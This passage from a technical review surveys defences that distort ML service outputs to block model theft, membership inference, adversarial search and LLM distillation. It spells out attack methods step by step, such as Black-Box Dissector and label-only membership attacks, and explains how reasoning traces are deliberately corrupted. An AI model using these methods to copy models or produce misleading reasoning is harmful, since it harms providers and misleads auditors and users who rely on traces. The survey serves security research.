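Even if the detector worked roughly as its designers want, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about 36,000 legitimate queries a year would get deliberately wrong answers. A large share of those queries would be unusual inputs.

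A rate that low would be hard to reach. A provider that used up Kariyappa and Qureshi's allowance of half a percentage point would lose about 5,000 correct answers in every million, even on inputs resembling the training data. The table also keeps the detection rate at 95% throughout, but a provider that lowered τ to give fewer customers wrong answers would catch fewer attackers.

The number of legitimate queries that get wrong answers depends on how quickly the attacker works. Suppose he sends 50,000 queries, the number that KnockoffNets used, to a service that receives a million queries a day and has a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. If he sends them all in one day, the service gives wrong answers to 47,500 hostile queries and 9,500 legitimate ones. If he spreads them over 50 days, at the 1,000 a day of the original example, it gives wrong answers to the same 47,500 hostile queries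 but to 499,500 legitimate ones. The same arithmetic applies to the detectors that providers of language models use to block or reroute requests, though a customer can see a refusal.

### Attackers who adapt

Kariyappa and Qureshi consider an attacker who treats the defence as part of the model and copies both. They concede in an early version of the paper that this would work with unlimited queries, but argue that an attacker with limited queries would get too few true answers, and that a provider could ban a customer who sent a large proportion of strange inputs. They did not test this argument, and such a ban would also shut out a clinic with unusual patients.

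*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes an attack that copes well with false answers, although it uses only labels. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sends an image, records the label and trains a first clone.
2. He uses the clone to estimate which part of the image produced the label, covers that part with random pixels and sends the image again. If the label changes, he has learned which other class the image resembles, which is the kind of information that confidence scores would have given him.
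3. He makes several copies of other images with random patches covered, averages the clone's own outputs on them, and uses the averages as extra training labels. This makes the next clone less likely to memorise individual wrong labels.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries.

| Threshold τ | Provider's accuracy | KnockoffNets clone | Black-Box Dissector clone |
|---|---|---|---|
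| No defence | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 91.2% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% |

At the strictest threshold, the provider's accuracy falls by 6.4 percentage points and the new clone's by 6.1, so honest customers lose slightly more than the thief does. The averaging in step 3 matters a great deal, because without it the clone's accuracy falls to 61.8%. The test covers only one dataset. The paper's description of the defence also doesn't mention outlier exposure, so the detector may have been weaker than the original. Even so, at a threshold of 0.5, which barely reduces customers' accuracy, neither attack lost more than about half a point.

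### An ensemble that disagrees about strange inputs

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi proposed a different way to make unfamiliar queries useless to a model thief. Their Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM) consists of five classifiers trained to answer familiar inputs correctly and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. The training penalises similarity between the probabilities that two members give to the same unfamiliar image.

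Only one of the five members answers each query. The provider chooses it with a secret hash function, which turns the image into a number. With an ordinary hash function, changing a single pixel would change the number, so an attacker could collect answers from all five members by altering an image slightly. The provider therefore uses a small neural network, trained on an unrelated secret task, as the hash function, so that a slightly rotated or brightened photograph usually goes to the same member. A clone trained on strange images gets contradictory answers, from which it can't learn a sensible rule.

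Kariyappa and colleagues also tested an attacker who queries the model with five altered versions of each image and averages the answers. The table gives the accuracy of KnockoffNets clones.

| Classifier | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | EDM | EDM, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
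| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

EDM beats Adaptive Misinformation on every dataset except the flowers dataset. Averaging restores more than half of the attacker's lost accuracy on the digits and flowers datasets and most of it on CIFAR-100, but doesn't help the attacker on the other two.

EDM does little against an attacker who has a few genuine images. On the clothing classifier, JBDA produced a clone with 73.3% accuracy from 150 genuine images and their altered versions, more than twice what KnockoffNets achieved with 50,000 images of other things. EDM reduced the clone's accuracy only to 72.3%, because slightly altered photographs of clothes aren't strange enough to make the ensemble's members disagree.

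The provider has to train and store five models, but each query runs only one of them and the small hash network, which adds about 2.5% to the computation for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the held-out test images fell by less than half a percentage point. No member is trained to be wrong about any particular input, which is an improvement on Adaptive Misinformation. But a customer with an unusual image still gets a prediction from one arbitrarily chosen member, and the training encouraged members to give different predictions on such images, so two photographs of the same rare rash could come back with different diagnoses.

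### Dropping the assumption about strange queries

The case for treating strange inputs as hostile assumes that attackers lack data. Providers keep their training sets secret, and someone who already had a large labelled collection could train a classifier without stealing one. *MISLEADER* disputes this, arguing that providers now train large models on vast amounts of public data, so attackers can gather similar data and send queries that look like anyone else's.

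Which side is right probably depends on the field. Labels are often much more expensive than images, so a thief with 50,000 unlabelled photographs of birds has ordinary inputs and still has a reason to steal the labels. Hospital scans are much harder to obtain in such numbers, so Kariyappa and Qureshi's assumption is more plausible in medicine. But a false answer to an unusual medical case could do serious harm.

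*MISLEADER* proposes replacing the deployed classifier with one that is accurate but hard to copy. In training, the provider simulates a thief by training a clone on the replacement's answers to training images that it has cropped, flipped, stretched or recoloured. The provider then adjusts the replacement to stay close to the original classifier on ordinary images while increasing the clone's error on the altered ones, and repeats both steps. The provider prepares three replacements with different network designs and returns the average of their outputs, which helps because a clone copies a model best when both have the same design.

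Against an attack that used full confidence scores, the defence cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 clone from 87.4% to 40.7%, and that of a CIFAR-100 clone from 58.7% to 15.3%. The provider's own accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%, since an average of several models is often more accurate than one. Clones built by label-only attacks lost much less accuracy, falling from 84.7% to 71.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.6% to 55.8% on CIFAR-100, where two rival defences did slightly better.

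These results don't properly test the argument about ordinary-looking queries, because both attacks used generated images. *MISLEADER* also reports results against KnockoffNets with images similar to the training data. There it improves on other defences by more than 5% in many cases, which is encouraging but a much smaller gain. The comparison did not include Adaptive Misinformation, and the paper leaves for future work attackers who change their strategy in response to the defence.

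The main advantage for customers is that no detector singles anyone out for wrong answers. To achieve this, the provider has to run three models on every query. Customers with poor cameras may be worse off, because the training deliberately makes answers to cropped and discoloured images hard to learn from. The accuracy figures cover only clean images.

### Whether a useful model must leak

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, showed that random errors are a poor defence. Let ρ be the highest probability, over all possible inputs, that the service returns a wrong label. If an attacker needs q queries to copy the undefended model, and ρ is below ½, he can copy the defended one with about

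8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ is a small probability of failure. He sends each query many times and takes the most common answer. They also tried a more efficient method on a simple linear classifier for handwritten digits. The attack took 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's prices, when every label was true. When the service reversed 40% of the labels at random, the attack took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. A service that was wrong 40% of the time would have no customers, and a thief could still copy its model for less than four dollars.

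This proof does not apply to Adaptive Misinformation, which gives the same false answer every time it receives the same flagged input. On those inputs the probability of an error can be close to 1, so a majority vote over repeated queries returns the same error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend defences whose errors depend on the input. But they found that one such defence, which answers each query with a slightly different linear classifier, failed against an attacker who averaged the labels of randomly chosen inputs. The attacker needed up to 10,000 queries for a rough copy and about ten million for a precise one. They conclude that a provider might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

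*SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, credits them with the broader claim, mentioned earlier, that any reasonably accurate model leaks enough to be copied. The proof is narrower, but the practical conclusion for Adaptive Misinformation is much the same. The service must answer familiar inputs truthfully because customers pay for those answers, so anyone with enough familiar inputs can collect the answers and train on them. The defence can therefore protect a model only while suitable inputs are scarce.

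Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Is this model mine?*, assume that providers can't prevent theft and try to recognise stolen models afterwards. They reason that a copy always contains information from the original's training data, which the owner can look for in the copy's behaviour. The provider can then gather evidence against a thief without having to give any customer a wrong answer.

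## Altered confidence scores against privacy attacks and adversarial search

Providers can also distort confidence scores to stop attacks other than copying. Membership inference reveals whose records are in the training data, and adversarial search finds inputs that make a classifier fail. Both usually depend on small differences in the scores, so a provider can try to mislead the attacker without changing the top answer or reducing measured accuracy. MemGuard does this against membership inference, and Adversarial Attack on Attackers does it against adversarial search.

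### MemGuard

A classifier tends to be more confident about examples from its training data than about new ones. An attacker who has someone's hospital record can send it to the service and feed the returned scores into a second classifier, which the attacker has trained to tell members (records in the training set) from non-members. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposes fooling this second classifier by making small changes to the scores, just as small changes to an image can fool an image classifier.

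The provider can't see the attacker's classifier, so it trains one of its own, g, which estimates the probability that a list of scores belongs to a member. Noise that made g give the wrong answer every time would be useless, because an attacker who knew about it would reverse his conclusions. Jia and colleagues therefore try to bring g to 0.5, where it can only guess. With true scores y, noise r and a distortion budget ε, they proceed in two phases:

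1. The provider looks for the smallest noise that leaves g guessing and keeps the top answer. It minimises ‖r‖₁ subject to g(y + r) = 0.5 and argmax(y + r) = argmax y, and the result must still be a valid set of probabilities. The search takes up to 300 small steps, and the provider repeats it with more weight on keeping the noise small.
2. The provider adds this noise with probability p = min(ε/‖r‖₁, 1), and otherwise returns the true scores. The expected distortion, p · ‖r‖₁, is then never more than ε.

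The service derives its random choice from a hash of a coarsened copy of the input, so the same record always gets the same answer. This is meant to stop attackers from comparing the answers to repeated queries.

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on records of places people had visited, Texas hospital records and images of tissue from cancer patients. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a defence, the best attacks were right 81.1%, 74.0% and 63.3% of the time, respectively. MemGuard reduced every attack to the accuracy of guessing at an average distance of about 0.8 on the location data and about 0.7 on the tissue images, without changing any labels. A defence that combined three classifiers trained on separate data also reduced the attacks to guessing, but it changed 56.3% of the labels on the location data. Jia and colleagues think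 changing even 1% of labels could be intolerable in finance and healthcare.

Customers who use the probabilities are still considerably worse off, partly because the budget limits only the average distortion. If the noise would shift a patient's scores by a distance of 0.8 and the budget is 0.4, then p, the probability of adding the noise, is 0.5. The clinic receives either the true scores or scores distorted by twice the budget, without knowing which.

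The direction of the distortion also matters. New patients are non-members, and non-members' top scores tend to be lower than members', so hiding their status will probably often mean raising the top score. True scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 might come back as 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, which is also a distance of 0.8. The clinic with its threshold of 0.60 would then skip a necessary referral.

### What the labels still reveal

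In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) found that MemGuard protected members much less than it had appeared to in the original tests. Four of the six attacks in those tests were not adapted to the defence. In the other two, the attacker either rounded the scores to one decimal place or trained a classifier on both noisy and true scores. Song and Mittal argue that attackers should instead train their own model, protect it with the same defence and design the attack around its outputs.

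They also replaced the attacker's neural network with simple rules. One rule is to guess "member" if the score for the correct label is above a threshold, with a separate threshold for each label. Another is to ignore the scores and guess "member" whenever the classifier's top answer is correct. The attacker can apply this rule because he already has the person's record and knows the right label.

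| | Location data | Hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy on training data | 100% | 99.95% |
| Classifier's accuracy on new data | 60.7% | 51.8% |
| Best attack without a defence | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Best of the original attacks against MemGuard | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Best of Song and Mittal's attacks against MemGuard | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| Guessing from the correctness of the label, with or without MemGuard | 68.7% | 74.2% |

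The last row follows almost entirely from the first two. When half the records are members, guessing from correctness is right with probability

½ + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)/2

For the hospital data this gives 74.1%. MemGuard can't reduce that figure because it doesn't change labels. It did remove nearly all the advantage that the scores gave attackers, since the best remaining attack on each dataset does hardly better than one using the labels alone. A provider could have achieved about the same protection by withholding the scores.

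A success rate of 69% overstates the risk to most individuals. On the location data, guessing that every correctly classified record belongs to a member identifies all the members but also wrongly identifies 60.7% of non-members. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, the attacker would name all 100 along with about 6,000 other people.

More elaborate attacks get finer information out of the labels. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, measure how much they can alter an input before its label changes. In logistic regression, the distance from an input to the boundary where the label changes is ln(p/(1 − p))/‖w‖, where p is the confidence score and w the model's list of weights. An attacker who knows the distance therefore knows as much as one who has the score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected something similar to hold for neural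 networks, and tested it as follows:

1. The attacker starts from an input that the classifier labels differently from the target record.
2. He moves it along the boundary towards the record, using only the returned labels, until he has a good estimate of the shortest distance.
3. He guesses "member" if the distance is above a threshold, which he has chosen by running the attack on a model of his own.

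A version that needs fewer queries rotates or shifts an image slightly and counts how often the label stays correct. On CIFAR-10, the distance method matched or beat an attack that read all the scores, and MemGuard barely changed the label-only results. On data other than images, an attack that added random noise to each record came within four percentage points of the score-based attack, but needed 10,000 queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call MemGuard and similar defences "confidence masking" because they obscure the membership signal in the scores but leave it in the labels. Li and Zhang reached the same conclusion in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020), and also found that members lie further from the decision boundary than non-members.

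However, *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a "one-shot" alternative, notes that earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few members of the training set if the attacker wants to avoid false positives. MemGuard may therefore still protect some people from being identified with high confidence. The experiments also used small training sets that classifiers memorise easily, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that every attack weakened as the training set grew.

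The remedies that worked in their tests act during training. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model, and strong L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which discourages memorisation. Both reduced the leak, even for unusual records. Song and Mittal warn that differential privacy significantly reduces accuracy at the desired levels of protection, so legitimate users get more wrong answers. But the provider can measure and publish that loss of accuracy, and it doesn't have to give anyone a probability it knows to be false.

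### Leading an adversarial search the wrong way

In a score-based search for an adversarial input, the attacker tracks the margin m, the gap between the raw scores of the correct answer and its nearest rival. This equals ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the classifier assigns to those two answers. The attacker makes small changes to the image, keeping only those that shrink the margin. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier gives a wrong answer.

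Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, make the margin appear to grow when it is really shrinking. They divide the possible margins into intervals of width τ and reverse the direction within each one. If the true margin is m, the service aims to return m′:

c = (⌊m/τ⌋ + ½) · τ

m′ = c − α · (m − c)

Here c is the middle of the interval, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and α sets the strength of the reversal. Chen and colleagues use τ = 6 and α = 1, so the middle of the interval from 0 to 6 is 3. A true margin of 4 becomes 2 and a true margin of 2 becomes 4, so an attacker who reduces the margin from 4 to 2 sees it rise and discards the change that was helping him. A margin above zero stays above zero, so the top answer does not change.

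The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier under Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes to the image. The other defences were random noise added to each input and adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial images. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and observed accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence.

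| | No defence | Random noise | Adversarial training | Adversarial Attack on Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.8% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| Calibration error | 3.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy after 100 attack queries per image | 39.4% | 60.8% | 78.3% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy after 2,500 attack queries per image | 0.1% | 49.2% | 67.4% | 80.6% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the defended classifier kept 62.5% accuracy after 2,500 queries, compared with 9.3% for the undefended one. In a CIFAR-10 test, the defence added about 0.15 milliseconds per image to a running time of one millisecond.

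### How a misleading score can be better calibrated

On its own, the reversal would badly distort the probabilities of borderline images. If only two answers are plausible, a margin of 1 means a probability of 73% and a margin of 5 means 99%, and the defence swaps them. The probabilities of clear images change much less. A margin of 11 becomes 7, and both correspond to probabilities above 99.9%.

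Chen and colleagues limit the damage by giving the service a second target. It adjusts the raw scores to minimise

|margin − m′| + β · |top probability − p\*|

where β weights the two aims and p\* is a calibrated probability for the top answer. They obtain p\* by temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen to give the best calibration on a set of test images.

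The service can meet both targets because the margin depends on the runner-up as well as the top answer. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the calibrated probability of the top one is 0.80. If the runner-up has the remaining 0.20, the margin is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the nine other answers share it equally, the margin is ln 36, or about 3.6. The service can return any margin between these values and still report 0.80 for the top answer. If the target margin is outside that range, the service cannot meet both targets.

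The service can mislead an attacker while still informing most customers, because the attacker compares margins across many nearly identical images and most customers read only the top probability for one image. The runner-up's probability is still unreliable, and in the example it could come back as 20% or 2%, depending on which would confuse an attacker. MemGuard can't separate the two uses in this way, because the confidence score an attacker uses to identify a member of the training data is the same one a clinic uses to decide whether to trust the answer.

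The improvement in calibration probably comes entirely from temperature scaling, which any provider can apply without a defence, rather than from the deception. Chen and colleagues compare their results with a classifier that had not been temperature-scaled, and when they made the reversal stronger or reduced β, the calibration error rose. The defence also cut the calibration error of an adversarially trained classifier from 19.0 to 5.9 points, which fits this explanation because that classifier's confidence needed far more correction. The experiments do show that a provider can mislead this kind of attacker without making the average top probability less reliable than before.

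### Attackers who change direction

Attackers can avoid the false margins by using only the classifier's labels. Chen and colleagues leave these label-only searches out of scope and consider them inefficient, because they need thousands of queries where score-based searches need dozens. When they tested one on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, 2,500 queries per image had almost no effect if the attacker could make only small changes, but accuracy fell to 10.4% with the largest changes allowed. Their defence would not prevent this, because it doesn't change the labels. Attackers can also train copies of the classifier to guide their search, which reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 49.6%, compared with 80.6% after Square Attack.

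A more basic weakness of the reversal is that an attacker can reverse his own rule. When he kept changes that increased the margin, the defended classifier's accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues responded with a smoother curve based on a sine wave, which misleads the attacker in only some parts of each interval. It kept accuracy at about 76% against the same attack. They also argued that working out which defence a service uses would take an attacker many queries and much manual effort.

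In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) showed that the attacker doesn't need to work it out. Their attacker tries to reduce the margin until he has made no progress for a while, then tries to increase it until he gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, allowing 2,500 queries for each. On the RegNet-Y classifier, this tactic reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% under the sine version, and from 79.9% to 17.5% under the original version.

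Their own defence breaks the curve into many short pieces. Within each interval, the returned margin rises with the true margin on some narrow strips and falls on the strips between them, so neither direction of search is reliable for long. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of four versions of Square Attack.

| Classifier | No defence | Original reversal | Sine version | Random noise | Dashed Line Defense |
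|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 40.6% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Random noise does better here than either version of Chen and colleagues' defence, which had easily beaten it earlier, but it also makes the classifier mislabel between 2.5% and 4.3% of the photographs when nobody is attacking. Dashed Line Defense does best and changes no labels. As with the earlier defence, its inventors chose the attacks they tested it against, and a later attacker may find a better attack.

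The new curve is much worse for users who rely on probabilities. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Fu and colleagues set no calibration target, and their service changes only the top answer's raw score. With their settings, the service reports a true margin of 5.0 for one photograph as 0.3, and a true margin of 5.1 for another as about 5.4. If only two answers are plausible, the classifier's confidence is just over 99% for both photographs, but the service reports 57% for the first and 99.5% for the second. For services where exact scores are less critical, Fu and colleagues recommend wider intervals, which strengthen the defence but distort the scores more.

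## Reasoning traces altered to spoil copying

A provider can distort a classifier's confidence scores without changing its top answer. But someone copying a language model usually trains on its output text, so to mislead them the provider has to alter that text, including the reasoning traces that customers may read.

### Why a copier wants the reasoning

A reasoning trace gives a student model the method as well as the answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that researchers often use to test language models, a man starts on the third floor and takes a lift to the floor whose number is six more than four times that. The final answer is 18, and a reasoning trace also contains the multiplication, the addition and their order.

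A language model learns from text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 200-token trace gives the student 200 predictions to practise, while the answer alone gives it one or two. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that learning only whether an attempt was right provides about one bit of information, while imitating worked text provides tens to thousands of bits per example.

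Distillation can make a small model much more accurate. When Javaheri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on three sets of maths problems rose from 34.5% to 61.1%. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) notes that distillation costs a fraction of what training a comparable model from scratch would, and that the copies often lose the original's resistance to harmful requests. Many providers now show customers only a summary of the trace. The defences in this section are for providers that want to keep showing all of it.

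### How antidistillation sampling chooses words

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random. A setting called temperature, τ, makes the draw more or less adventurous. Antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities so that the teacher more often picks tokens that would harm a student trained on them:

1. As in prediction poisoning, the provider uses a stand-in for the copier's model, here a student with parameters θ. It measures the stand-in's error ℓ on a set of reasoning problems and computes the gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ), which points in the direction of greater error.
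2. It saves a second copy of the stand-in with parameters θ + εg, where ε is tiny (0.0001 in the experiments). This copy is slightly worse at reasoning.
3. Before the teacher writes each token, both copies of the stand-in compute their own probabilities for it, given the text so far. For every possible token x, the provider calculates

   Δ(x) = [ log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ) ] / ε

   which is positive for tokens that the worse reasoner finds more likely.
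4. The teacher draws its next token with probability

   p′(x) = (1/Z) · exp( log p_T(x)/τ + λ · Δ(x) )

   where p_T(x) is the teacher's original probability, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, this is ordinary sampling.

The provider wants to know how much a student's error would rise after one training step on token x. For a small step, that rise is proportional to ⟨g, ∇log p(x; θ)⟩, the inner product of the error gradient and the direction in which the student would move. Computing it directly would take a separate gradient for every vocabulary token at every position. But the same inner product measures how much log p(x) changes when the parameters move along g, and the two copies of the stand-in provide that change for the whole vocabulary at once. Gradient redirection avoids a similar computation for classifiers.

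Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the temperature is 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for the likelier token and +0.5 for the other. The new probabilities are about 0.46 and 0.54, so the token that was less likely is now slightly more likely. If both tokens continue the sentence sensibly, a reader will hardly notice. However, the formula doesn't exclude tokens that make no sense. If λΔ is 8 for a token that the teacher would normally pick once in 10,000 draws, that token gets about the weight of one with a probability of 0.3.

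Each token requires two extra passes through the stand-in. Savani and colleagues used a teacher with seven billion parameters and a stand-in with three billion, so the extra passes involve almost as many parameters as the teacher. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues measured speed and memory use on an Nvidia H100 processor in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026). Generation slowed from 828 to 465 tokens per second, and peak memory rose from 20 to 39 gigabytes. A batch of 64 responses took 89.2 seconds instead of 25.8. The lower speed explains only part of that increase, which suggests that the defended model also wrote nearly twice as many tokens. Customers who pay by the token would be charged for the extra ones.

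### Accuracy of the teacher and the student

Savani and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model itself made by distillation. The stand-in was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family. They compared the defence with raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse to learn from. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student below its accuracy before any copying while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%, whereas raising the temperature did so only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

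Dao and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with the same three models. The table gives averages over three runs. The student's accuracy before any copying was 43.5%. The last column shows how OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored samples of the teacher's traces for fluency, from 1 to 100, without regard to whether the mathematics was right.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
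| None (temperature 0.9) | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97.3 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.016 | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96.4 |
| λ = 0.024 | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88.5 |
| λ = 0.032 | 79.1% | 50.8% | 64.5 |
| λ = 0.040 | 66.3% | 40.4% | 36.6 |

The weakest setting leaves the teacher's accuracy intact but gives no protection. At λ = 0.032, the student loses about half of what it would have gained by copying. Its accuracy falls by 6.7 percentage points while the teacher's falls by 10.3, so customers lose more correct answers than the copier does. Only the strongest setting makes copying pointless, and at that setting the teacher gets a third of school arithmetic problems wrong.

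The evidence on harder problems is mixed. Savani and colleagues report that the defence clearly hurt students' performance on MATH as well. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, the student's MATH accuracy stayed between 13.1% and 14.0% at all four strengths, hardly different from the 14.1% it reached by copying undefended traces.

### Correct answers after unusable reasoning

The accuracy figures count only final answers, and a teacher can give a correct final answer after writing nonsense. Some of the examples that Savani and colleagues published show this. In one, the teacher had to calculate how much a painter earned this month if he sold twice as much as last month. At a strength that left the teacher with 70.8% accuracy, the trace consisted mostly of the word "fiber" and a statement that the model isn't designed to help with painting charges, but the teacher then solved the problem correctly.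 At a much higher strength, the teacher wrote long passages about rodents and alcohol, mixed with Chinese characters, before correctly calculating that the birds in a forest eat 1,080 beetles.

Dao and colleagues found similar failures at higher accuracy. A teacher with 78.9% accuracy correctly calculated that a farmer needed two more cows, but its response contained about 300 repetitions of "Piston". They call this "anti-distillation hacking", because the defence scores well on both usual measures by ruining the reasoning and keeping the answer. Their test procedure probably helps preserve the answers, because it adds a fixed phrase introducing the final answer, so the model has to state one even if its text has already broken down. A customer's own software might not add such a phrase.

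The fluency scores in the table suggest how common the problem is. At λ = 0.032, the teacher still gets 79% of answers right, but fluency has fallen by a third. The judge was told to give at most 24 points to any trace containing text in a foreign script, so the average partly reflects how many traces switched languages.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse text. The average trace had about 600 repeated tokens, and 59% of its length was meaningless. But these results come from much higher strengths of the defence, with λ from 0.08 to 0.18. Even at 0.08, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.6%, from 88.9% without a defence. No provider would sell a model in that state, so these figures overstate how bad the text would be for customers.

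### Who needs a readable trace

An altered reasoning trace can be useless or harmful to people who need the reasoning, even when the conclusion is correct. A schoolchild learning to work out how many cows to buy needs to see the steps, though someone who only wants the number can ignore them. An auditor needs to know why a model recommended refusing a loan, and a developer whose coding assistant has deleted the wrong file needs to find the step where it went wrong.

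Dao and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for 50 GSM8K problems, with the teacher at about 79% accuracy. They called a trace strictly valid if its important steps were correct, the answer followed from them, and nothing necessary was missing. Under antidistillation sampling, 31 of the 50 traces passed. The teacher answered 40 of the problems correctly, but nine of those answers, more than a fifth, came with reasoning that failed at least one of the three tests, so a student or auditor should not have accepted it.

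The check did not include the undefended teacher, so it doesn't show how many of these faults the defence caused. Dao and colleagues also point out that a valid trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A careful auditor would have reason to distrust even unaltered traces, but with a defence of this kind the provider adds faults on purpose.

### Training the defence into the model

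Running a stand-in student for every token takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have tried to train the teacher to write protected traces by itself. Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), which Li, Tan and colleagues published in 2025, retrains the teacher's output layer with an objective that makes its text harder for a student to learn from. The provider then doesn't need to run a stand-in when it answers customers.

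Hartman and colleagues say that DOGe's traces look plausible at first but change the subject abruptly or repeat the same point in different words. In one example, the trace for a savings problem contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line". They left DOGe out of their own comparison, arguing that retraining a model on a narrow set of problems makes it forget other skills.

Dao and colleagues did run DOGe, using its inventors' code, and found that the results depended heavily on when they stopped the training. In some runs, the teacher's accuracy collapsed to about 31%. The usable versions had teacher accuracies of 83% to 87% and student accuracies of 55% to 57%. A student that copied the undefended teacher reached 57.5%, so these versions reduced accuracy for customers by up to six points and gave very little protection. The provider also has to retrain the model to change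 the strength of the defence. Neither group gives a readability score for DOGe, so the evidence against its text consists of a few examples.

Conflict-aware logit adapters, or CALA, are the alternative that Dao and colleagues propose. The provider leaves the teacher unchanged and adds a small network, the adapter, which corrects the raw scores from which the teacher computes its probabilities. The training repeats these steps:

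1. The provider runs a stand-in student on some of the teacher's traces and moves its parameters a short distance in the direction that makes it worse at predicting them. If φ stands for the parameters and L for the prediction error, the worsened stand-in has parameters φ⁺ = φ + ρ · ∇L(φ)/‖∇L(φ)‖, where ρ is the length of the move.
2. It adjusts the adapter so that the teacher's probabilities come closer to those of the worsened stand-in. It considers only the 50 tokens that the stand-in rates most likely at each position, which excludes most nonsense, and gives more weight to positions where the stand-in is unsure.
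3. It also pulls the probabilities back towards the teacher's original ones, and towards those of one of the teacher's middle layers, which tend to be fluent but less specific.
4. If these aims conflict, it increases the weight on protection.

The weight in step 4 is

w = max( 0, κ − ⟨u, a⟩/‖a‖² )

Here u is the adjustment that would best preserve the text, a is the one that would best protect it, and κ is 0.5 in the experiments. The adapter moves by u + w·a. If the two adjustments are unrelated, w is 0.5. If they are equally large and point in opposite directions, w rises to 1.5, and if u already goes far enough in the protective direction, w is zero. Without this rule, keeping the text readable could cancel the protection.

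When the model answers customers, the provider multiplies the adapter's correction by a strength δ between 0 and 1. The provider can change δ without retraining. CALA also adds much less overhead than antidistillation sampling. A batch of responses took 31.5 seconds, compared with 25.8 seconds without a defence, and memory use hardly changed.

The table gives CALA's results on GSM8K, again averaged over three runs.

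| Strength δ | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.4% | 56.1% | 97.5 |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94.1 |
| 0.80 | 79.9% | 47.7% | 87.5 |
| 0.85 | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79.3 |

When the teacher's accuracy is about 80%, CALA's traces are much more fluent than those of antidistillation sampling, and the student learns less from them. Part of the gain in fluency may come from CALA's lower temperature, which was 0.5 or 0.75, compared with 0.9 or 1.0 for antidistillation sampling. The check by hand found 36 of 50 CALA traces strictly valid, compared with 31 for antidistillation sampling, but Dao and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish a real difference.

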